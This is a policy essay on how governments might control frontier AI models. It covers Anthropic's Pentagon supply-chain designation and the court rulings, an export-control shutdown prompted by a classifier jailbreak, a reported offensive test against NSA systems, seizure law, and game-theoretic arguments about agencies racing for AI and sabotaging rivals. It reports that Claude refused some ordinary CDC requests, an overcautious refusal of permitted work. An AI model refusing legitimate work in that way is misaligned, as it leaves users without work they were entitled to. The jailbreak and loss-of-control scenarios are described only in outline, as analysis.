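Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect, so its case rested on whether it could trust the company. Lin held that the older statute covers covert acts such as planting malicious code, not a company's open refusal of a contract term. She also found that Hegseth had asserted that milder measures would not work, but had not examined any, and that the government had given Anthropic no chance to respond before it acted.

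Her main constitutional finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin pointed out that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and a contract worth up to $200 million. Nobody in the government's records mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

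Lin did reject Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, thought she had still given too little weight to the Pentagon's problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) stressed the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a serious argument for buying from another company, but a weaker one for calling the supplier a security threat, because the Pentagon can cancel a contract without doing so.

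On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on the wider wording of the 2018 Act. The majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny), so in their view training Claude not to do certain things counts as manipulating how the product works.

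Anthropic argued that it could not access a model once the Pentagon was running it. The majority replied that the Pentagon would need new versions, and that each would have whatever behaviour Anthropic had trained into it. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." He accepted that Hegseth had preferred a "clean break" to studying every contractor's every use of Claude. He also held that the lack of advance notice had done no harm, because Anthropic could respond afterwards and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

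The majority's strongest argument is the one about future versions, though it applies equally to every other AI developer. Its evidence that Claude had already failed the government is weaker. The court cited occasions when Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. Government lawyers repeatedly raised one of these in California, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version. That version refused some requests until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the court relied on.

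Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that the verbs around "manipulate" in the statute, such as "sabotage", show that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She added that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts disagree less about the statutes than their results suggest. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older and narrower law. But the courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin attributed the action to Anthropic's public criticism, while the majority attributed it to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Michael's memorandum supports Lin's view, because it listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the things that had increased the risk. In support of the majority's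 view, Anthropic had campaigned for AI regulation for years without losing its contracts, and the government acted when a deadline about a contract term ran out. Both motives were probably present. If so, the case may depend on whether the government can prove it would have done the same without the press coverage.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full court. It argues in its petition that the ruling extends a law about hostile foreign actors to every government contractor (summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.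 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the government's claim that the case raises no broadly important question is hard to reconcile with Henderson's warning.

The surviving order is narrower than Hegseth's original announcement. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, a contractor must keep Anthropic's products out of its Pentagon work once a contracting officer applies the order to its contract. The contractor may still use Claude in unrelated business.

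The Pentagon did not get control of Claude, and it gave up much of its own use of the model. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. By 20 November, however, Michael said that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities". In the same interview he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. His complaints went well beyond the two limits over which the talks broke down.

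The Pentagon did gain influence over other developers. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and every supplier has now seen what can happen to a company that refuses. Anthropic could afford to refuse. It told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, yet it went public on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion. A smaller developer that depended on defence contracts would have had a much stronger reason to sign.

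### The export-control directive

Export controls gave the government a faster way to act and reached far more users. Under US rules, showing a controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export, known as a deemed export, even if it happens in California. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the directive covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The firm knew of no earlier case of the United States using export controls against a particular frontier model.

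The technology site TechSpot reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not check the nationality of all its users in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the directive did not bar from using them. The shutdown also locked out Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier, with classifiers that send dangerous requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that defend computer networks. The government said it had learned of a jailbreak that got round Fable 5's classifiers and would give the public some of the hacking ability Anthropic had reserved for those organisations.

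People still disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also competes with it, had reported the method to the Commerce Department. Anthropic said the government described the problem only verbally. The company called the jailbreak narrow and said that publicly available models such as GPT-5.5 had similar weaknesses. It argued that nobody could release a new model if every developer had to meet this standard. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had reviewed the research, found some of the results valid but nothing that justified such a reaction. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued that a jailbreak that unlocked a cyber weapon had to be considered serious.

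Stamos had seen the research. Anthropic's argument does not depend on trusting the company's claims about its own product, since anyone with access to GPT-5.5 can test it. But a jailbreak of a stronger model can be more dangerous than a similar jailbreak of a weaker one, and the government has not published what it saw.

The Commerce Department lifted its controls on the models in two stages. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes a letter of 26 June in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Fable 5 remained unavailable. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and by 1 July both models were available again to their intended users.

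At the same time, and possibly in return, Anthropic promised closer cooperation with the government. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the company said it would give federal authorities its frontier models before release to test for weaknesses, and set up teams of its own researchers to keep its models from conflicting with government priorities. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity and a shared plan for responding.

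The executive order of 2 June had only asked developers for early access. Ten days later the government switched off a model that Anthropic had released without briefing the government, and by the end of the month officials had a promise of early access. TechSpot concludes that the directive was in effect a way to force the cooperation that the order could only request. The timing is consistent with that, but also with the government's explanation, because a jailbreak can be discovered only after people have the model. A promise in a company announcement is much weaker than a legal duty, but this one has force because the government has shown that it can switch the models off.

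The directive also affected other companies. Wingrove and Metz report that OpenAI, at the administration's request, initially limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. No published directive named OpenAI. For a short time, officials in Washington had a say in who could use the newest models of two leading developers.

This gave the government control over the model's supply, but no copy of the model and no new right to use it. It even cut off some of the NSA's own staff. The main advantage of this kind of control for the government is speed. The Commerce Department needed one afternoon to restrict supply, while the Pentagon needed months of negotiation and a formal designation to exclude Anthropic from its contracts, and then had to defend the decision in two courts. The Commerce Department's decisions are also harder to challenge, because the Export Control Reform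 Act of 2018, the usual basis for such controls, exempts them from the ordinary rules for court review of agency decisions. A company can still claim that the government violated the Constitution, but a court might take months to decide, and Anthropic was losing customers every day.

### The report that Mythos broke into the NSA

One popular explanation for the government's haste was the claim that Mythos had broken into nearly all of the NSA's classified systems within hours. TechSpot traces the claim to *The Economist*, which got it from Senator Mark Warner, who was quoting General Joshua Rudd, the head of both the NSA and US Cyber Command. According to Warner, Rudd said it "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours." TechSpot says this happened during an authorised exercise in which testers act as attackers.

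The public knows about the test only through a journalist's report of what Senator Warner remembered of a general's summary. No agency has confirmed the account, and the journalist has warned that context is missing. TechSpot calls the exchange "Senate testimony" in one place and a "briefing" in another. The difference matters because testimony, unlike a private briefing, usually leaves a transcript.

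Rudd may well have said something close to this, since he was in a position to know the result and Warner had no obvious reason to invent it. But the sentence leaves out almost everything needed to judge the test. "Our" systems could mean the NSA's, the military's or a sample the testers chose. Classified networks normally aren't connected to the internet, so somebody presumably brought the model inside and gave it initial access, and human experts may have guided it from there. In the AI Security Institute's published tests, Mythos could take over a small undefended network once it had initial access. If the NSA's testers gave it a similar start inside real networks, the result would be alarming for the NSA but would not show that an outsider with Mythos could break in.

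The claim also doesn't explain the directive very well. TechSpot dates Warner's account to 11 June, one day before the Commerce Department acted, but the government's stated reason was the jailbreak. If the test did succeed, any leak of Mythos's abilities through Fable 5 would be more worrying, and the NSA would have a strong reason to keep using the model itself.

### Equity stakes

A government can also buy shares in the company that makes the model. In August 2025 the United States took about 10% of Intel, the chipmaker, for $8.9 billion, paying with subsidies it had already awarded to the company. The government got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that month that the Pentagon was considering stakes in large defence contractors too.

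The same approach would be expensive with a leading AI developer. A 10% stake in Anthropic would cost almost $200 billion at its November valuation, and Anthropic has no comparable subsidy that the government could convert into shares. A small stake with special rights would be cheaper. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government received a "golden share", a single share that lets it veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. China used a similar device in 2021, when a state-backed investor took 1% of a main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which gave it the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

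A golden share in an AI developer could let a government block a foreign sale or learn early about a new model. It could also carry a veto over the model's release if the company agreed, which it might do if it needed something else from the state. In August 2025, for example, Nvidia and AMD accepted a demand for 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. A government that can switch a model off could similarly offer to leave it running in return for a veto.

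### Compelled access

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use, was passed in 1950, early in the Korean War. Its main power lets the president require a company to accept certain national defence orders and fill them before other customers' orders. In 2020 the government used it to order ventilators from General Motors. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime, though the maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

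It is unclear whether the Act could have given the Pentagon an unrestricted Claude. The Commerce Department's rules generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were regular terms. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the Claude Gov it already had, without those limits in the contract, and that the rules let the Commerce Department direct a supplier to accept. The Pentagon's argument is fairly strong, because removing a contractual limit takes no engineering. It would be much weaker if the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to do things it refuses to do, since the company could say that the government was ordering a new product. No court has decided whether the government can use the Act to force either change.

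The Act also lets the government demand information. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order under it that required developers to report on their most powerful models and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An intelligence service might value such reports, but they would not give it the models' weights.

American courts came close to deciding in 2016 whether the government can force a company to change its own software. The FBI obtained an order that Apple write software to help it unlock the iPhone of a man who had killed people in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, arguing among other things that code is speech and the government may not compel it. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case. An AI developer ordered to retrain a model could also argue that the order compels speech.

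In Britain, a minister can use the Investigatory Powers Act to serve a technical capability notice, which requires a communications company to maintain the ability to help with surveillance warrants. This can include removing encryption that the company itself applied. A judicial commissioner, who must have been a senior judge, has to approve the notice. In February 2025, newspapers reported that Britain had used a notice to demand access to encrypted backups that Apple's customers store online. A secrecy rule kept Apple from confirming this, but it withdrew its strongest encryption from British users. In August, the US director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to drop the demand.

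An AI company might count as a telecommunications operator under the Act's very wide definition, though no public case has settled this. A notice could then help the agencies read what people type to a chatbot, which for many users is more revealing than their email. But the power concerns communications and does not obviously extend to a model's weights or the requests it refuses.

China's National Intelligence Law is much broader. It requires all organisations and citizens to assist, and allows intelligence officers to demand cooperation and requisition communications equipment and buildings. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. The law does not mention models or weights, but it could cover them because it does not limit the kinds of help an agency may request. Lawyers for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, argued in 2018 that it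 does not authorise the state to make manufacturers plant spying devices. Some scholars also read the duty to assist more narrowly than many Western officials do, because the text requires help "in accordance with the law".

The more important difference is what a company can do after it receives a demand. Anthropic refused in public, sued the government twice and won one of the cases while continuing to sell its products. Apple took its objections to a British tribunal, which refused to keep the existence of the case secret. A Chinese developer has no independent court to hear such a case, and it risks a great deal by announcing a refusal. The state may therefore never need to issue a formal order, which makes it very hard for outsiders to know how often Chinese agencies ask for access or what they receive.

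### Outright seizure

The US government did not take a model's weights by force in either dispute. A president who tried would face the precedent set by the Supreme Court in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that the army could not fight without steel. On 2 June the Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president needed authority from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that Truman's order had it from neither.

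Courts today rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when he acts with the approval of Congress, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its wishes. Truman was in the weakest position, because in 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize factories in labour disputes and decided against it.

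A president who wanted to seize an AI company today would look for a statute that allowed it. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A section of the Selective Service Act of 1948 is more promising. It lets the president place compulsory orders for "articles or materials" for the armed forces, and take possession of the "plant, mine, or other facility" of a company that refuses. Congress wrote it with weapons and raw materials in mind, and it applies to things that Congress has authorised the government to buy exclusively for military or atomic energy use. Government lawyers could argue that a data centre is a "facility" and a military version of a model is an "article". Courts might well reject this argument, but a determined president could rely on it until they ruled. Congress could also remove the doubt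 by passing a law that authorised such a seizure.

Even a lawful seizure would cost money. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, which usually means its market value. In 1951 the Supreme Court made the government pay for losses it had caused while running a coal mine it had seized during the Second World War. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Court held that trade secrets can also be property, and the weights of a closed model very likely qualify. Buying out Anthropic's shareholders at November's prices would cost almost $2 trillion.

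Taking only a copy of the weights might cost the government far less, because the company would keep its own copy and could go on selling access. The company could claim compensation for the value it lost, but the loss from a copy that stayed inside the NSA would be hard to prove. A government that wanted a model for its intelligence services and didn't want to run a business would have good reason to take only a copy. But it would get no right to the next version, and it could not force the engineers to make one, since they could resign.

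Truman held the steel mills for 55 days before the Supreme Court ruled against him, and the mills could then be given back to their owners. An agency that controlled a developer's data centre could copy even a very large model in about a day. If a judge ruled against the agency two months later, the judge would find it very hard to check that it had deleted every copy.

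## Why would rival agencies race to take control first?

Two intelligence agencies might race to seize a powerful AI system because each fears what the other would do with it, even if both would be better off leaving it alone. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how this can happen and what might prevent it.

### The seizure game

Suppose agencies in two rival states can each seize an AI system or leave it under shared control. The table shows one agency's payoffs in two versions of this game, and its rival's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured what a real agency would gain or lose.

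| This agency | Its rival | Payoff in version 1 | Payoff in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the system shared | Leaves it shared | 3 | 4 |
| Seizes it | Leaves it shared | 4 | 3 |
| Leaves it shared | Seizes it | 0 | 0 |
| Seizes it | Seizes it | 1 | 1 |

In version 1, an agency does better by seizing the system, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival seizes too. Both agencies therefore seize the system and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

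In version 2, each agency prefers shared control to having the system to itself, perhaps because a seized system might not obey it, or because sole possession would invite an attack. An agency still gets nothing if it holds back and its rival does not. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and seizing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Restraint is therefore at least as good as seizing when *p* is at least one half.

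Two agencies that wanted shared control would still both seize the system if each saw a 40% chance that the other would hold back, because seizing would be worth 1.8 and restraint 1.6. If inspections raised that estimate to 60%, restraint would be worth 2.4 and seizing 2.2.

In version 1, an agency that is sure its rival will hold back still gains most by seizing, so confidence alone does not lead to restraint. Inspections help in this version only if they catch a seizure early enough for the rival to respond. Suppose the probability of this is *q*, and the rival then takes a copy of its own, leaving each agency with 1. Seizing from a rival that holds back is now worth 4 − 3*q*, which is less than 3 once *q* is above one third. When *q* is one half, the agencies are in the same position as in version 2, and each does best by holding back if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do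 the same. When *q* is 90%, a likelihood of about 6% is enough.

Verification is most useful when it is fast. This is a problem with AI because a thief may need only a day to copy a model. Inspectors would be more likely to notice the thousands of chips needed to run the model at scale.

The game also assumes that the agencies choose only once. Real agencies deal with each other for decades, and the fear of later retaliation often makes rivals cooperate. But this fear is weaker if the winner might gain a lead so large that the loser could never retaliate.

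Countries without a leading AI developer could now end up with nothing. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, argue that the US export-control order against Anthropic showed that the country where a model is made can withdraw access within days, even from its allies. They report that two countries control about 90% of the computing power for frontier systems, so most other states cannot build a rival to the best models. They recommend that these states negotiate guarantees of access, use open-weight models and pool their resources, but an intelligence service might also consider theft.

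### A model of the race

The seizure game leaves out how carefully the winner handles the system. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes this in a model where *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. When µ is large, capability affects the outcome more than skipping precautions does.

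The winner's system works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe system, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* is the teams' enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, while at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its own choice alone. They do this for three levels of knowledge. For two teams with µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

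| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 23% |

Knowledge raises the danger because it lets teams see when caution might lose them the race. A team that knows neither side's capability has an even chance of winning. If it cuts safety slightly, it gains a little on its rival but risks a disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, and with µ = 2 the risk outweighs the gain. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it is weak. At enmity 1, a team with capability 0.6 would choose a safety level of only 0.3.

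When everyone's capability is public, the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead. The runner-up can overtake the leader only by setting its safety lower than the leader's by more than the lead. This is not worth the extra risk if the leader's safety is no higher than the lead divided by the level of enmity, so the leader chooses that level of safety. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead accepts a 20% chance of disaster, while a leader that is only 0.2 ahead accepts an 80% chance.

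More competitors usually make disaster more likely. At enmity 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60%, even if nobody knows anyone's capability. Knowing more about capabilities usually raises the risk too, but when cutting corners matters much more than skill and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than for each to know only its own.

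The exact percentages mean little outside the model, which assumes that every precaution slows a team down and that nobody can steal from a rival or sabotage it. The first assumption is doubtful for an intelligence agency, which would want to do some testing anyway because it has little use for a system that ignores its orders. The link between a narrow lead and less caution is more believable, because an agency a month ahead of its rival has less time to check what it has seized than one three years ahead.

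The race model need not undermine the case for verification, even though inspectors produce information, because the two concern different kinds of information. In the seizure game, an agency needs to know whether its rival has kept its promise, while in the race model the danger comes from knowing how good the rival's system is. Inspectors could therefore help most by confirming that nobody had broken the agreement and reporting little else. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that an AI system might inspect a data centre and report only whether the centre complied, though it describes the idea as speculative. Ordinary spying does not separate the two kinds of information, because an agent who can find out whether a rival is cheating will usually also learn how far it has got.

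### What theft saved the Soviet Union

Theft is one way to narrow a lead, and the best-studied case is the Soviet theft of American atomic secrets. Klaus Fuchs was a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb. In June 1945, weeks before the first test, he gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist at the laboratory, independently passed on some of the same information. The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American design on 29 August 1949, about four years after the United States tested the original.

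In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that spies had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months in building an atomic bomb. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates one to two years. If he is right, theft shortened the American nuclear monopoly by between a fifth and a third. Soviet progress supports an estimate of that size. In 1951 Soviet scientists tested their own design, which was lighter and about twice as powerful as their 1949 copy of the American bomb. Still, there is no way to test how long the programme would have taken without the spies, and the scientists may have used lessons from the copy in their own design.

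The Soviet Union also lacked uranium, which limited how much time the stolen plans could save. It had to find the ore and build reactors before it could make any plutonium. Yulii Khariton, the chief designer of the Soviet bomb, recalled being told that about 100 tonnes of uranium compounds found in defeated Germany had saved roughly a year. By that account, the German uranium saved perhaps half as much time as the espionage, or even as much.

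A lack of chips could hold back a service that steals an AI model, much as a lack of uranium could hold back one that steals plans for a bomb. Unlike the plans, though, the model's weights are a finished product, so a service with enough chips could have a working system within days or weeks. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. A single theft could erase the American lead for a while.

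The Soviet case also shows how badly the leading state can misjudge its lead. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. In early September, American aircraft detected radioactive debris from a Soviet test. Largely in response, President Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb in January 1950. The theft had made the Soviet Union safer from an American monopoly, but it also brought forward the race for the hydrogen bomb.

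### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that cannot catch up with the leader in AI might try to hold it back instead. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, expect this and hope it will produce a standoff. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first because the other could still destroy it.

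The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. A state that alone had such a system might develop weapons that let it dominate everyone else, including nuclear powers. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would also be in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop such a project whether they expect it to succeed or fail.

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing better AI systems, as the most likely route to a lead that rivals can't overcome. It gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if these copies made research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take one year, and a lead of a few months could become decisive.

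Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a series of escalating responses. A worried state would first spy on a rival's AI project. It could then sabotage the project secretly, for example by tampering with the training data or getting an insider to damage the model. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then missile strikes, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. They put stealing the weights at the same level as secret sabotage because it also reduces the rival's lead.

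They think developers would struggle to prevent all this. Training often fails for ordinary reasons, which makes sabotage hard to spot, and a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as one on the surface. A state that expected its rivals to wreck its bid for dominance would have little reason to attempt one. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that states explain in advance what would provoke them, allow inspections, agree not to fortify data centres and build them far from cities.

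History gives this prediction mixed support. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The United States did not attack the Soviet programme either. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have them, so each has a strong reason not to strike the other.

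#### Could a rival see the danger coming?

Sabotage can deter only if states can tell when a rival is close to superintelligence. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold writes that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack needlessly, or might miss a new technique that needed few extra chips. He points to DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025 although they had been watching Chinese AI for years. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions whether great powers would recognise the critical threshold in time.

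Spying to monitor a rival also looks much like spying to overtake it. An American company that found a Chinese agent near its model weights could not easily tell whether the agent had come to measure the company's progress or copy the model.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race. They argue that states would spy on each other and fear surprises whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM, and that inspections and clear warnings would at least reduce mistakes. This is a good defence of inspections, but it gives little reason to expect a stable standoff if states refuse them.

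#### Where is the line?

A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney ask which step would justify an attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt frontier AI development, adds in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that training a model to program better will usually make it better at AI research too. A state could therefore approach a recursion without starting a project that looked like one.

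Abecassis also finds the plan circular. Rivals are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but without inspections they cannot tell when to carry out the threat. He would set the threshold much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place, because outsiders can see both. This would also delay many of AI's benefits.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a fully automated research programme is a usable red line, since in most projections it would take months or years to reach superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence can work with a vague line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because an attacker that blacked out a country would know it had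 done something extreme, while a laboratory that let its AI do slightly more of the research each month might sincerely believe it had crossed no line.

#### Would sabotage stop a project, or start a war?

Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than delay an AI project. Developers keep saved copies of a model during training and could restart from one. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium-enrichment machines, probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games he has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them. A delay might not deter a government that thought winning the race would make it permanently secure.

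Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delay is still useful. A state that expects sabotage must spend money on protection instead of research, and if it refuses inspections and fortifies its data centres, other states learn something about its intentions. They add that critics often judge MAIM by the rules of nuclear deterrence. MAIM relies on prevention, so a threatened state does not have to prove who attacked it or survive a first strike.

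In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues that the strongest forms of sabotage are not believable threats. He thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that trying would mean starting a war over uncertain evidence. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) had warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

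Hendrycks and Khoja regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. A government that shared their view of superintelligence might well agree. Its rival would probably see the sabotage as a foreign state's attack on its soil, and the danger of escalation depends on how the rival sees it.

Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI industries, and to spread out and protect their data centres so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also propose making the AI industry more resilient. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which needs data centres to stay vulnerable. Much of the disagreement is about how fast superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small and uneven advances, none of which would let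 one state disarm another, so he thinks a preventive attack would gain little. If AI systems that improve themselves could give one state a decisive lead within a year, well-protected data centres would also protect a state trying to dominate the others.

Iran has already used drones to attack data centres, as Clancy and Naugle (2026) note in *AI Sovereignty*, a study of how states might weaken each other's AI resources. These attacks make it harder to dismiss a war over AI as science fiction, but hitting data centres in wartime is a smaller step than starting a war to stop a rival's research.

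Sabotage also works better for stopping a system during training than for taking one away from an agency that already has it. A frontier training run needs a huge number of chips working together, often in places that satellites can see. Once the model is finished, an agency can keep copies of the weights in several places. Destroying one data centre would then reduce how much the agency could do with the model, but the agency would still have it. States that rely on sabotage therefore have a reason to act early, when the evidence is weakest.

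### Rivalry within one government

Agencies of the same state compete too, usually for money, credit and influence over the ruler. Losing to another agency does not normally threaten the country, so the payoff of zero for losing is less frightening than it is between states. A president can also order two agencies to share a system and dismiss officials who refuse. Nobody has that authority over both the United States and China, which have only agreed to talk.

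In 1940 American codebreakers learned to read Japan's most secret diplomatic messages, a source that both the US Army and the US Navy wanted. They agreed that the army would decode messages sent on even dates and the navy those sent on odd dates, partly to divide the work and partly so that neither would get all the credit. They later took turns, month by month, to deliver the results to President Roosevelt. The arrangement kept either service from monopolising the source, but it awkwardly split messages about the same negotiations between them. Truman created the NSA in 1952 after looser attempts to coordinate military codebreaking had failed.

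In Nazi Germany, Hermann Göring used surveillance technology to strengthen his own position. In 1933 he set up the Forschungsamt ("research office"), an agency that intercepted communications, answered to him personally and controlled nearly all telephone tapping in Germany. When he handed the Gestapo, the secret police, to Heinrich Himmler in 1934, he kept the Forschungsamt, so Himmler's police had to ask a rival's agency for wiretaps.

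Competing agencies may also steal the same thing twice. In 2016 the security company CrowdStrike found that two groups of Russian hackers had broken into the computers of the Democratic National Committee, which runs the US Democratic Party. The US government later attributed one group to Russia's military intelligence service and the other to its foreign intelligence service. Both groups had stolen the same passwords, and CrowdStrike saw no sign that they were working together. Two services that wanted an AI developer's model weights might also break in separately, which would give the developer two chances to notice an intruder.

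Some agencies would rather let another agency take the risk. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA and the Pentagon argued about who should pay for and operate the armed Predator drone. George Tenet, the CIA's director, questioned whether his agency should fire the drone's missiles at all. An agency that expects blame when a new system fails may hesitate over AI in the same way.

The American disputes of 2026 look more like poor coordination than a race. The NSA kept using an Anthropic model after the Pentagon blacklisted the company, and the Commerce Department's order later cut off access for some of the agency's staff. No public evidence shows that either department was trying to take the model from the other. The White House could settle such a conflict if it learned about it and wanted the agencies to share.

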